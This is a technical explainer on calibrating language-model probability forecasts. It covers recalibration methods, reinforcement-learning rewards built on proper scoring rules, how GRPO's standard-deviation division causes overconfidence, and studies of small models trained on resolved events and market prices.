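Platt scaling could not have produced the gains in AUC. Some of the gains might have come from answers or probabilities the models had already written in their reasoning, so Sarfati and colleagues repeated the comparison without those cases. GLM-4.5-Air's AUC was still 0.110 higher with the probe (95% interval 0.069 to 0.149). For GLM-4.7-Flash the gain was 0.055, and the interval just included zero. At least one model thus had usable information about its own errors that its stated confidence did not reflect.

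Much of that information seems to be present before the model starts to reason. Probes that read Eternis-Forecaster's activations at the end of the prompt reached an AUC of about 0.76. In a related test on the 32-billion-parameter version, the confidence it stated with reasoning and the confidence it stated without reasoning had a rank correlation of 0.90.

A probe requires access to the model's activations, so outsiders can't use one on most commercial models. It also requires training data, in this case nearly 12,000 answers to 3,945 resolved questions for each GLM model.

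### New questions and new models

Platt scaling needs far less data because it fits only two numbers, but it still needs resolved questions. Among 100 forecasts of 70%, the number of events that happen will often differ from 70 by five or more through luck alone. The questions must also have resolved after the model's training cutoff, so a bot maker who switches to a new model on its release day has none yet.

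Reusing a correction on a new setup or benchmark is risky. Grok's calibration on BTF-2 got much worse when another system supplied its research, so a correction fitted to one setup could be wrong for the other. The AIA Forecaster lost about half of its gain from Platt scaling when the scaling was fitted to a different benchmark.

A correction fitted on one set of questions can make forecasts worse on another. Dai and colleagues applied the corrections they had fitted on Metaculus and Polymarket questions to 3,208 questions from the prediction market Kalshi. Platt scaling raised the ECE of Qwen3-32B's forecasts from 0.097 to 0.148 and their Brier score from 0.238 to 0.251. This is probably because few events in the original data happened, so the fitted correction lowered forecasts, while the Kalshi outcomes seem to have been more evenly split. The Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator reduced the ECE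 to 0.059 and the Brier score to 0.228. But it raised AUC only from 0.651 to 0.658, so nearly all of its benefit on the new questions was again in calibration.

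## How the training reward changes a model's probabilities

Platt scaling and the other corrections leave the model unchanged. Developers can also train a model to state better probabilities, and the result depends on what the training rewards.

Reasoning models usually learn through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A program checks each answer and gives 1 point if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Like the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues criticized, this rewards guessing. If the model also states a confidence, that number doesn't affect the reward. A right answer earns 1 point whether the stated confidence is 55% or 100%, so the reward doesn't encourage the model to report doubt.

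### Adding a Brier term

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, made the confidence count. In their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), the model gives an answer, writes an analysis of what could be wrong with it, and states a confidence $q$. If $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = c - (q-c)^2 .$$

At 90% confidence, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one −0.81. A wrong answer at 10% confidence loses only 0.01.

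It might seem that a model could avoid the penalty by giving an answer that is certainly wrong, with 0% confidence. But suppose an answer has a probability $p$ of being right. By the same algebra that proves the Brier score proper, its average reward is

$$p^2 - (p-q)^2 .$$

The best confidence is $q = p$, which gives an expected reward of $p^2$. This is highest for the answer most likely to be right, so sacrificing accuracy for calibration does not increase the expected reward.

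If the log score replaced the Brier term, a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would beat a sincere attempt with a 50% chance of success. The wrong answer would earn zero, while a sincere attempt with probability $p$ of success would earn at most $p + p\log p + (1-p)\log(1-p)$ on average, which is negative whenever $p$ is below about 65%. Damani and colleagues prove that the penalty must be bounded for the combination to work, and the log score's penalty is unbounded.

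The researchers trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from more than one paragraph. To create uncertainty, they removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the training questions. They trained another copy of the model on 15,000 mathematics problems.

| Test questions | Training | Accuracy (%) | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
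| HotpotQA | None | 39.7 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| | RLVR | 63.0 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| | RLCR | 62.1 | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Six other sets, after HotpotQA training | None | 53.3 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| | RLVR | 53.9 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| | RLCR | 56.2 | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Mathematics | None | 56.1 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| | RLVR | 72.9 | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| | RLCR | 72.7 | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| Five other sets, after mathematics training | None | 47.8 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
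| | RLVR | 52.5 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| | RLCR | 50.9 | 0.25 | 0.60 |

RLCR greatly improved calibration, with almost no loss of accuracy on the kinds of question it was meant for. RLVR never required the model to state a confidence during training, so the researchers asked for one after its answer. On HotpotQA, its results match those of a model that always states 100%, with an ECE equal to its error rate and an AUC of 0.50. Its ECE was still lower than the untrained model's because its accuracy had risen. On the six other datasets, where accuracy hardly changed, RLVR made ECE worse.

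RLCR also raised AUC, which Platt scaling cannot do. A separate model trained to judge the RLVR model's answers did about as well as RLCR on HotpotQA (an AUC of 0.66 and an ECE of 0.07) and separated right from wrong answers better in mathematics (an AUC of 0.78 against 0.67). But RLCR needs only one model, and it had a higher AUC on unfamiliar questions, although its ECE of 0.21 there is still poor.

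The reward seems to affect calibration more than the written analysis does. When Damani and colleagues told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA rose only from 0.03 to 0.09. Asking the RLVR model to write one lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

The proof describes the best possible model, which training may not produce. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that the adjustments that improve accuracy can conflict with those that improve calibration, and proposes separate rewards for the reasoning and the confidence. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that the model learns only from the confidence values it produces during training. If it always gives 95%, it never receives the higher reward that 60% would have earned.

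### How a model learns from one outcome at a time

In a yes/no forecasting question, the event is fixed and the model only chooses a probability. It cannot gain by picking a wrong answer, so any proper score can serve as the whole reward, including the log score. The usual training algorithm is group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which works as follows on a question whose outcome is known:

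1. The model writes several forecasts, each with its own reasoning.
2. The scoring rule gives each forecast a reward.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each one. The difference is the forecast's advantage.
4. The algorithm adjusts the model to make text with a positive advantage more likely and text with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose a model's four sampled forecasts for an event are 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, and the event happens. If the reward is the negative Brier score, the average reward is −0.30.

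| Forecast | Reward if the event happens | Advantage if it happens | Advantage if it does not | Average advantage if 60% of such events happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.64 | −0.34 | +0.26 | −0.10 |
| 40% | −0.36 | −0.06 | +0.14 | +0.02 |
| 60% | −0.16 | +0.14 | −0.06 | +0.06 |
| 80% | −0.04 | +0.26 | −0.34 | +0.02 |

A single outcome always pushes the model towards certainty. Here the 80% forecast gains most, and a forecast of 100% would have gained more. The 60% forecast gains most only over many similar questions, some of which resolve "no". Real events don't repeat, so calibration depends on the model applying what it learns from one question to similar ones.

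### Dividing by the standard deviation

The original version of GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which keeps the adjustments at a similar size from question to question. In the example this does no harm, because the rewards are equally spread out whether or not the event happens. But suppose the four forecasts are 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, and 70% of such events happen.

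| Forecast | Advantage if the event happens | Advantage if it does not | Average advantage | Average after division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.085 | +0.215 | +0.005 | −0.66 |
| 70% | −0.015 | +0.085 | +0.015 | −0.03 |
| 80% | +0.035 | −0.065 | +0.005 | +0.32 |
| 90% | +0.065 | −0.235 | −0.025 | +0.38 |

Without the division, the correct forecast of 70% has the highest average advantage. With it, 90% does. The standard deviation is 0.057 when the event happens and 0.168 when it does not, so the division shrinks the penalties for overconfidence about three times as much as the rewards for it. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, work out which probability the model then learns to report. For a yes/no event with a true probability $q$, and standard deviations $\sigma_1$ if it happens and $\sigma_0$ if it does not, it is approximately

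$$\tilde q = \frac{q/\sigma_1}{q/\sigma_1 + (1-q)/\sigma_0},$$

which is 87% in the example. As the forecasts move up, the two standard deviations grow further apart and the target moves up again.

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, had already shown an extreme case of this. They invented 20 categories of event, each with its own hidden frequency, and trained a minimal model to choose a probability from 1% to 99% for each category. With the division, the trained model gave 99% for every category with a frequency above one half and 1% for the rest. Its ECE was 0.239, compared with 0.002 without the division. Both versions were on the right side of 50% equally often, but the division lowered AUC from 0.82 to 0.75, because a model that uses only two probabilities cannot rank the events within each group.

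The researchers repeated the test with a real language model, Qwen3-4B, and real biology experiments. The model had to give the probability that suppressing a particular gene would strongly affect a pattern of activity in human cells. ECE was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it, while accuracy was nearly the same. The 0.292 figure somewhat overstates the practical danger, because the researchers kept training after the model's reward on validation questions had started to fall, and a developer would probably have stopped earlier.

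Ye and colleagues found the same problem when they trained the open model GLM-4.5-Air to search for news and forecast real-world events, using questions from Polymarket. The division made both the Brier score and the log score worse, whichever served as the reward. The model's most likely outcome was right about as often as before, so the scores worsened mostly because calibration did. Its forecasts became too extreme, although the formula for questions with several outcomes can also make forecasts not extreme enough.

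Dividing by the standard deviation can also impair abstention. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) trained models to answer only above a confidence threshold stated in the prompt. Models trained with the division abstained about equally often whatever the threshold. This makes sense if a higher threshold means a larger penalty for errors, because in a group where every sample is either a wrong answer or an abstention, the division gives the same advantages whether the penalty is 1 point or 9.

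The remedy is to leave out the division by the standard deviation. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) introduced a variant that does this, called Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), for a different reason. In mathematics, the division gives extra weight to problems that the model almost always or almost never solves. Dr. GRPO also drops a division by response length, which had favoured short right answers and long wrong ones. Damani and colleagues also left out the standard deviation in RLCR.

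### Five proper scores as rewards

Under any proper score, a forecaster expects to do best by reporting its actual belief. Turtel and colleagues tested whether the choice of score still matters by training OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b with Dr. GRPO and five different scores. Each question came with summaries of news articles from before a cutoff date, and the event resolved 7 to 90 days later. The model wrote eight forecasts for each of the 7,076 training questions and five for each of the 965 test questions.

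Two of the rewards were the Brier and log scores. The third, the spherical score, is the probability given to the actual outcome divided by $\sqrt{p^2+(1-p)^2}$. The other two belong to a family that gives some parts of the probability scale more weight than others. For a forecast $p$, the penalty is

$$\int_p^1 (1-t)\,w(t)\,dt \;\text{ if the event happens,} \qquad \int_0^p t\,w(t)\,dt \;\text{ if it does not.}$$

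With a constant weight $w(t)$, this is half the Brier score. The log score corresponds to a weight of $1/(t(1-t))$, which grows without limit near 0% and 100%. The Beta(2,8) score has most of its weight at low probabilities, and the Beta(8,8) score has most of it near 50%.

| Reward | Brier score | Log score | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.186 | −0.559 | 0.110 | 0.725 |
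| Log | 0.165 | −0.513 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Brier | 0.165 | −0.519 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | −0.527 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | −0.522 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | −0.554 | 0.095 | 0.737 |

All five rewards significantly improved the Brier score. The log reward cut ECE by more than half. Beta(8,8) improved calibration least. Its weight is tiny at both ends of the probability scale, so a model loses almost no reward by giving 3% where it should give 10%.

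AUC rose by at most 0.026, much less than ECE fell. Platt scaling might therefore provide much of the same benefit, but Turtel and colleagues did not test a recalibrated version of the untrained model. Taking the median of the untrained model's five forecasts lowered its Brier score to 0.179, which achieved about a third of the gain from training with the log or Brier reward.

### Bias, information and noise

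To find out what the training had changed, Turtel and colleagues used a method that one of them, Ville Satopää, had developed with others in 2021. It attributes differences in Brier score to bias, information and noise. Bias is a tendency to forecast too high or too low overall, as when a weather forecaster adds ten points to every chance of rain. Information is variation in the forecasts that correlates with the outcomes, such as the variation that comes from consulting a barometer. Noise is variation that doesn't correlate with the outcomes, such as the variation caused by the forecaster's mood. The method estimates all three from a model that assumes normally distributed hidden variables underlie both the outcomes and the forecasts.

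The table shows how much each source lowered the Brier score, as a percentage of the untrained model's score. A negative number means the source raised the score.

| Reward | Less bias | Less noise | More information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 6.1 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| Brier | 5.8 | 0.4 | 3.7 |
| Spherical | 6.4 | −0.4 | 2.2 |
| Beta(2,8) | 6.6 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| Beta(8,8) | 3.7 | −1.6 | 3.7 |

For every reward except Beta(8,8), the largest gain came from reducing bias. The trained models gave low probabilities much more often than the untrained one, which suits a set of questions where 28.5% of events happen. The training questions had almost the same base rate (27.0%), so this part of the improvement might not carry over to questions where "yes" is more common.

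Ye and colleagues reached a similar result with a different method. They saved the news articles that GLM-4.5-Air had found before and after training, then had both versions forecast from each collection. When both versions used the same articles, the trained version's Brier score was about 0.06 better (on Brier's original scale from 0 to 2). Using the articles found after training instead of those found before improved scores by only 0.011 to 0.016, including the scores of two unrelated models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 4.6. With no articles, the trained version still scored 0.035 better, which is more than half of its advantage when both versions had the same articles.

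The log and Brier rewards produced nearly equal scores in different ways. Averaging several forecasts removes noise but adds little information, so it should help the Brier-trained model more, because its forecasts are noisier. Taking the median of five forecasts raised that model's AUC from 0.751 to 0.771 and the log-trained model's from 0.741 to 0.752. Someone who can make only one forecast per question might prefer the log-trained model because it is steadier.

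The Brier reward's slight lead in Brier score came from a single training run per reward and disappeared when Turtel and colleagues trained three more models with each of the top two rewards. In these runs, the log reward had the slightly better average Brier score (0.1651 against 0.1662), and the average AUC was 0.7395 for both. The log reward still had the better ECE (0.043 against 0.066), though one of its three runs scored 0.063, within the range of the Brier runs. The difference in information and noise also persisted. Turtel and colleagues did not repeat the training for the other three rewards.

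All five rewards used the same training settings, and some might do better with settings tuned to them. Average response length ranged from 363 tokens with the spherical reward to 2,692 with Beta(8,8), so the models used different amounts of computation. The study used one base model and one set of news questions, so it is better evidence that proper scores can have different effects in training than that any of them is best.

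### Confidence in one answer and between two

All these rewards train a model to express confidence as a number attached to an answer or event. In *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) tested whether such training carries over to another way of expressing confidence. In their first task, the model answers a question and states its confidence. In the second, it sees two questions and picks the one it is more likely to answer correctly.

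They used supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. For each training question, they sampled several answers from the model and measured how many agreed with the most common one. They then looked up how often answers with that level of agreement were right, and trained the model to state that figure as its confidence. For the second task, they trained it to pick the question its answers agreed on more. The training questions covered academic subjects, school mathematics and trivia.

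The training worked well on new questions of the same kinds. GPT-4.1 mini's ECE on school mathematics fell from 0.75 to 0.04 and its AUC rose from 0.53 to 0.76, with little change in accuracy. The next table shows its stated confidence on three sets of questions outside the training subjects: common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), medicine (MetaMedQA) and law (LegalBench).

| Training | AUC, misconceptions | AUC, medicine | AUC, law | ECE, misconceptions | ECE, medicine | ECE, law |
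|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Stated confidence | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Comparing two questions | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Both | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Training on stated confidence helped on unfamiliar subjects but did not improve calibration on misconceptions. Training on comparisons did not help the model state its confidence. ECE stayed high, as expected, because the comparison task contains no numbers. But AUC did not improve either, even though it measures the ordering that a comparison requires. Training on stated confidence also did not make the model better at picking the question on which its answers agreed more.

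Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the model learns the two tasks as separate skills, even though both depend on how much its answers agree with each other. Training on both together gave the best results on unfamiliar subjects. Over the three sets combined, AUC for stated confidence was 0.76, compared with 0.73 after training on stated confidence alone, and AUC for comparisons rose from 0.67 to 0.73. Llama 3.1 70B showed a similar gain in AUC for stated confidence, but its AUC for comparisons was slightly lower after joint training (0.66 against 0.69), so the benefit may depend on the model.

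The study did not include forecasts of future events, which differ from stated confidence in an answer more than the study's two tasks differ from each other. A model that has learned to state its confidence in trivia answers may therefore still need training on forecasts.

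## Small models trained on resolved events

Training on resolved questions is cheap enough for universities and small companies, and several have built forecasters this way and compared them with much larger models. The smaller models often get better Brier scores, but this may only reflect better calibration, because they have learned from thousands of outcomes, while nobody has trained or recalibrated the larger models for the task.

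### Forecasts that beat the crowd

Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) at the University of California, Berkeley, built the first system to come close to a human crowd. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* describes how it searched for news, summarized the articles and averaged six forecasts, three from GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) and three from an older GPT-4 that the researchers had fine-tuned.

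To get training examples, the researchers ran their system on questions that had resolved before June 2023. They kept a forecast and its reasoning only if it had a better Brier score than the crowd on the forecasting site. This selection encourages overconfidence. If the crowd gives an event 70% and it happens, only forecasts above 70% beat the crowd. Most events the crowd puts at 70% do happen, so most of the forecasts kept are too high. They therefore discarded forecasts more than 15 points from the crowd's and used the average of the forecast and the crowd's as the training target, so no target was more than 7.5 points from the crowd's. This left 13,253 of the 73,632 forecasts, and they could afford to train GPT-4 on 6,000 of them.

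On 914 later questions from five forecasting sites, the system had a Brier score of 0.179, compared with 0.149 for the crowd. Removing the fine-tuned model raised the system's score to 0.186, and also removing the news search raised it to 0.206, so searching helped almost three times as much as fine-tuning. Standard recalibration did not improve the system, which suggests that it trailed the crowd mainly in discrimination.

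One side experiment anticipated the later work on small models. With the same news search, a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 scored 0.183, slightly better than GPT-4 Turbo without fine-tuning.

### A 14-billion-parameter model against o1

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on the outcomes of resolved events. Three of the five researchers work at Lightning Rod Labs, which sells a platform for generating training questions. The company's later Foresight models compete on ForecastBench.

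The researchers began with an open 14-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek and about 10,000 resolved questions from Polymarket. For each question, they chose a random moment while the market was open and supplied news headlines from before that day. The reward was the negative Brier score. ReMax performed best of the training algorithms they tried. Like Dr. GRPO, it does not divide by the standard deviation. They trained the model on each question only once, in order of date, because repeated passes would have let it memorize outcomes.

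The researchers then added 100,000 questions generated by the company's software. The Brier score fell from 0.197 to 0.195, a difference that could be due to chance. Averaging seven forecasts lowered it to 0.193.

They compared this average with o1, OpenAI's leading reasoning model of December 2024, which received the same question text. The paper does not describe averaging or recalibrating o1's forecasts. The results changed between versions of the paper. An earlier version used about 3,300 test questions. The final version, from November 2025, used 1,265 and took stricter precautions against leakage.

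| Forecaster | Brier score, earlier version | ECE, earlier version | Brier score, final version | ECE, final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained 14B model | 0.193 | 0.042 | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| o1 | 0.197 | 0.090 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket price | 0.162 | 0.043 | 0.151 | 0.043 |

The trained model was as well calibrated as the market in the earlier version but not in the final version, though it still beat o1.

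These figures also allow a rough estimate of what recalibrating o1 would have done. Removing the gap in every bin lowers the Brier score by the average squared gap, which is never less than the square of the average gap:

$$\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}(\bar y_b - \bar p_b)^2 \;\ge\; \text{ECE}^2 .$$

Recalibration with hindsight would thus lower o1's Brier score by at least 0.008 in the earlier version, to 0.189, and the same correction would bring the trained model to 0.191. In the final version, the corrected scores are 0.193 for o1 and 0.186 for the trained model. These figures are rough, because the true reductions may be larger than the minimum, and a correction fitted on other questions would lower the scores by less. But they suggest that the small model was about as good as o1 at discrimination, or slightly better, and that much of its advantage was in calibration.

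### Betting against the market

Turtel and colleagues also simulated bets at Polymarket's prices. If the model gave an event a 70% probability and the price was 60 cents, the simulation bought one share for 61 cents, including one cent for fees. The share paid $1 if the event happened and nothing otherwise. If the model's probability was below the price, the simulation bet against the event in the same way.

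The model could make money even though the market had a much better Brier score. Suppose the price is 60 cents, the true probability is 65% and the model's forecast is 90%. The forecast is much further from the true probability than the price is, but buying at 61 cents still earns 4 cents on average. Profit depends on whether the forecast is on the same side of the price as the true probability, while the Brier score also penalizes the forecast's distance from that probability.

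The simulation placed a bet only when the expected profit exceeded the model's own ECE. In the earlier version, the trained model made $127 on 2,193 bets, or 5.8 cents per bet, and o1 made $92 on 1,718 bets, or 5.4 cents per bet. The trained model placed more bets partly because its lower ECE gave it a lower threshold. The trained model's advantage over the market was about ten percentage points when the price was between 35 and 65 cents, and it disappeared when the price implied a probability above 80% for either outcome.

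In the final version, the profits were $52 and $39, and the trained model's return was about 10%. An investor could not count on this return, because the simulation assumed that one share was always available at the last quoted price. Any remaining leakage would also have increased the measured profit.

### Questions written from the news

Prediction markets supply only a limited number of resolved questions. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, describe how to make more of them. All four researchers are at Lightning Rod Labs. Their method has three steps:

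1. Software freezes a collection of news articles at a cutoff date and writes a yes/no question about something that should be settled later.
2. The model in training sees only articles from before the cutoff and gives a probability.
3. A separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads later news and decides what happened. The researchers discard questions that it cannot settle with high confidence.

They trained the open model Qwen3-32B on 5,120 such questions, with the log score as the reward. They tested it on 500 more questions of the same kind and on 293 that people had written for Metaculus. They compared it with Qwen3-235B (April 2025), an open model from the same family with seven times as many parameters, which had the same limits on information but no recalibration. The last column is the Brier score minus the square of ECE, as in the estimate for o1.

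| Questions | Model | Brier score | ECE | Brier score minus ECE² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | Qwen3-32B | 0.247 | 0.218 | 0.200 |
| | Qwen3-32B, trained | 0.179 | 0.104 | 0.168 |
| | Qwen3-235B | 0.211 | 0.191 | 0.175 |
| Generated from news | Qwen3-32B | 0.243 | 0.173 | 0.213 |
| | Qwen3-32B, trained | 0.198 | 0.060 | 0.194 |
| | Qwen3-235B | 0.226 | 0.170 | 0.197 |

The trained model led the larger one by about 0.03 on both sets. After the subtraction, the leads shrink to 0.006 and 0.003, so most of each lead probably came from calibration. Training also seems to have improved the model's discrimination, to roughly the larger model's level. Sampling alone does not explain the gain, since the median of seven forecasts from the untrained model scored 0.239 on Metaculus and 0.248 on the generated questions.

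The untrained models were weak baselines. Qwen3-32B did little better on either set than always predicting 50%. The paper includes no proprietary frontier model, so it shows that training can make up for size within one model family, but it doesn't show that a small model can match the best available.

Some of the outcomes could also have leaked into Qwen3's training data. The test forecasts start in February 2025, but Qwen3 came out in April 2025 and its developer has not published a training cutoff. All three rows for each set would share this advantage, so leakage would distort their absolute scores more than the comparison between them.

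### Questions without a list of answers

A model can get a yes/no question right by luck, and training then rewards whatever reasoning it wrote. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) instead used open-ended questions, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025. The model must name a person and give the probability that the name is right. The researchers, from academic institutes in Tübingen, released their model, OpenForecaster-8B, with its data and code.

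Language models wrote about 745,000 questions from 248,000 news articles, and filtering left 52,183. More than 40% of the questions selected at an intermediate stage contained the answer, even though the prompt prohibited this. Training on unfiltered questions made the model worse.

The reward also had to change. Under Damani and colleagues' reward, an answer with a 10% chance of being right earns at most 0.01 on average, barely more than the zero for answering "Unknown" with zero confidence. A model trained this way answered "Unknown" in about 40% of samples. Chandak and colleagues added another point for a correct answer, which raises that average to 0.11. "Unknown" answers then fell to about 4% of samples, and accuracy improved without loss of calibration.

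The main comparison was with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two open models that OpenAI released in August 2025, though not its best model at the time. For each question, every model received the same five news passages, all from at least a month before the question resolved, and none was recalibrated. On 302 questions from May to August 2025, OpenForecaster had the better Brier score but gave the right answer slightly less often, so its better score came from the confidence it assigned to its answers. On 449 yes/no questions from Metaculus, gpt-oss-120b was clearly better.

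The format of the training questions matters. Chandak and colleagues found that training only on open-ended questions did not improve forecasts on Metaculus's yes/no questions, and that training only on yes/no questions did almost nothing for open-ended ones. A mixture worked best overall, and the final model's training included about 2,000 yes/no questions.

Training also made the model's long-range forecasts somewhat more consistent. Contradictions fell by 15% across ten rules, by the measure based on guaranteed trading profits. However, the model broke the simplest rule, that the chances of an event and its opposite add up to 100%, more badly than before.

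Training only on forecasts also improved calibration on factual and scientific questions, including SimpleQA. Better calibration can reduce hallucination if a program replaces every answer below, say, 10% confidence with "I do not know", though the model learns no new facts. Steyvers and colleagues found that training on one way of expressing confidence did not carry over to another. Here the model always gave a short answer with a probability, which may be why the skill transferred.

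In all the studies above, the model in training read evidence that another program had gathered. Ye and colleagues instead trained GLM-4.5-Air, which is not a small model at 106 billion parameters, to search for its own evidence. They also had it forecast each event on several dates, so that they could grade several forecasts against one outcome. On 230 events from March to May 2026, its top choice was right 50.5% of the time, up from 41.6% before training. Its Brier score, on the original scale from 0 to 2, fell from 0.731 to 0.626. Giving every outcome the same probability would have scored 0.771.

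### Market prices as a substitute for outcomes

A single outcome gives only noisy information about an event's probability. In an Oxford thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2025) measured how much this noise matters by training a model with 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics problems whose answers lay between 25 and 75. In one version, the reward compared the model's number with the correct answer. In another, the reward compared it with one random draw of either 0 or 100, with the correct answer as the percentage chance of drawing 100. After 512 examples, the model got about 75% of problems right in the first version and 65% in the second. A version that rewarded only the correct format reached about 67.5%, so at this scale the noisy rewards were useless or slightly harmful.

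Levy therefore trained models on Polymarket prices instead of outcomes. He took the 512 most heavily traded markets and gave the models a short news summary for each. He used the log score with the market price in place of the outcome, so the best possible forecast was the price itself. Models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters averaged between −0.31 and −0.42 after training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, scored −0.62 with the same summaries and no recalibration.

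This score measures agreement with market prices, not with outcomes. A model that learns to copy prices perfectly can only forecast as well as the market. The small models had been trained on hundreds of other prices collected at the same time, so they may have learned what prices on popular markets usually look like. The score also does not separate calibration from discrimination. Claude improved much more than the small models when given longer summaries, which fits Levy's explanation that the short summaries had left little for a more capable model to use.

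When Levy trained models on outcomes, they ended up assigning 50% to every question. He blamed the noise, but added in an October 2026 note that he had used the version of GRPO that divides by the standard deviation, which weakens the result. The Lightning Rod models, which were trained on thousands of questions without dividing by the standard deviation, did learn from outcomes.

### Supply chains and research ideas

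A small or cheap model is most likely to do well in a narrow field, where it can learn regularities that a general model is unlikely to have learned. *Forecasting Supply Chain Disruptions with Foresight Learning* (Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim, 2026) used monthly indexes of disruption for 25 countries and 88 products. The model is given recent news and the last two values of an index, and forecasts whether the index will jump by more than one standard deviation of its usual monthly changes. All three researchers are at Lightning Rod Labs.

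They trained gpt-oss-120b as their forecaster on 4,972 questions by adjusting a small number of added parameters. They compared it with GPT-5 (August 2025), which received the same prompt and news but no recalibration. The 452 test questions covered October 2025 to January 2026, and 10.4% resolved "yes". The last column gives the share of jumps among the 10% of questions with the highest forecasts.

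| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE | Jumps in the top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained gpt-oss-120b | 0.079 | 0.053 | 35% |
| GPT-5 | 0.120 | 0.130 | 9% |
| Untrained gpt-oss-120b | 0.143 | 0.174 | 13% |
| Past frequency for every question | 0.095 | – | – |

GPT-5 scored worse than a constant forecast of 10.4%, which would have scored 0.093. Full recalibration would have made GPT-5 at least as good as the constant forecast, but it would not have helped it find the jumps. Of the roughly 46 questions in each model's top tenth, 16 were jumps for the trained model and 4 for GPT-5, which is about what random selection would give. The numbers are small, but they are much clearer evidence of better discrimination than the comparisons on general news.

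The source of the discrimination is less clear. The model may have learned how these indexes move, for example whether a sharp rise tends to reverse the next month, rather than how to interpret news. A simple regression on past index values would help settle this, but the paper does not include one.

In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) tested whether models can predict which of two research methods scored higher on a benchmark. The model reads the research goal and a description of each method. The researchers presented each pair in both orders and counted an answer as correct only if the model picked the right method both times, so random guessing scores 25%. They work at TCS Research, part of an Indian IT services company, and the science institute IISER Pune.

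Supervised fine-tuning raised Qwen3-8B from 20.1% to 77.1% on 869 pairs. GPT-5 scored 61.1% with the same descriptions and its highest reasoning effort. The models gave no probabilities, so the entire gain is in discrimination rather than calibration.

The test is easier than forecasting the future, however. No method appears in both the training and test pairs, but both sets come from the same leaderboards and years, so a model can learn which kinds of method tend to win on them. Some versions that had to explain their choices wrote that one method was more recent, although the descriptions contained no dates.

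Mule and colleagues also tested 705 pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis and chemistry, with results published in 2024 or later. The fine-tuned model that had scored 77.1% scored 45.7% on these pairs, about the same as GPT-5's 46.0%, and the best trained version scored 49.1%. On 1,750 pairs that another team compiled, the best version scored 67.5%, compared with 51.4% for that team's own system, which used GPT-4.1 (April 2025) and a search for related papers. Some of what the small model learned therefore applies to new material, but its large lead over GPT-5 did not extend to other fields.

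## Two open models trained to frontier scores

In 2026, two companies reported that they had trained open models to match leading general models on forecasting questions about subjects such as politics, business and technology. Mantic, a London company that competes in Metaculus tournaments, trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to score just above Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Future Principle trained a much smaller model and reported that it beat Claude Opus 4.5. Mantic's result is more convincing, because every model in Future Principle's test did worse than a forecaster who always says 50%.

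### Mantic's forecaster

Mantic described its system in *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a March 2026 guest post for Thinking Machines, whose training service it used. In the research phase, search agents collect and summarize material about the question. For a question on whether the United States would attack Venezuela before 2026, they would look for news of the military build-up in the Caribbean, statements by President Trump and reports on Venezuela's economy. A second model then receives the summary in its prompt and makes the forecast. Mantic trained only this second model.

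The questions all ask whether an event will happen before a certain date. The model does not state a probability directly. It writes a mixture model for when the event will happen, which is a set of scenarios, each with a weight and its own spread of possible dates. If scenario $k$ has the weight $w_k$ and gives a probability $F_k(t)$ that the event happens by date $t$, the forecast is

$$P(\text{event by } t) = \sum_k w_k\,F_k(t).$$

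Suppose the model gives 30% weight to a scenario in which a crisis is already building and the event has a 70% chance of happening before the deadline. It gives the other 70% to a scenario in which little changes and the event has a 5% chance. The forecast is 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 24.5%. The method also prevents the contradiction of giving a later deadline a lower probability than an earlier one, as long as both forecasts use the same mixture.

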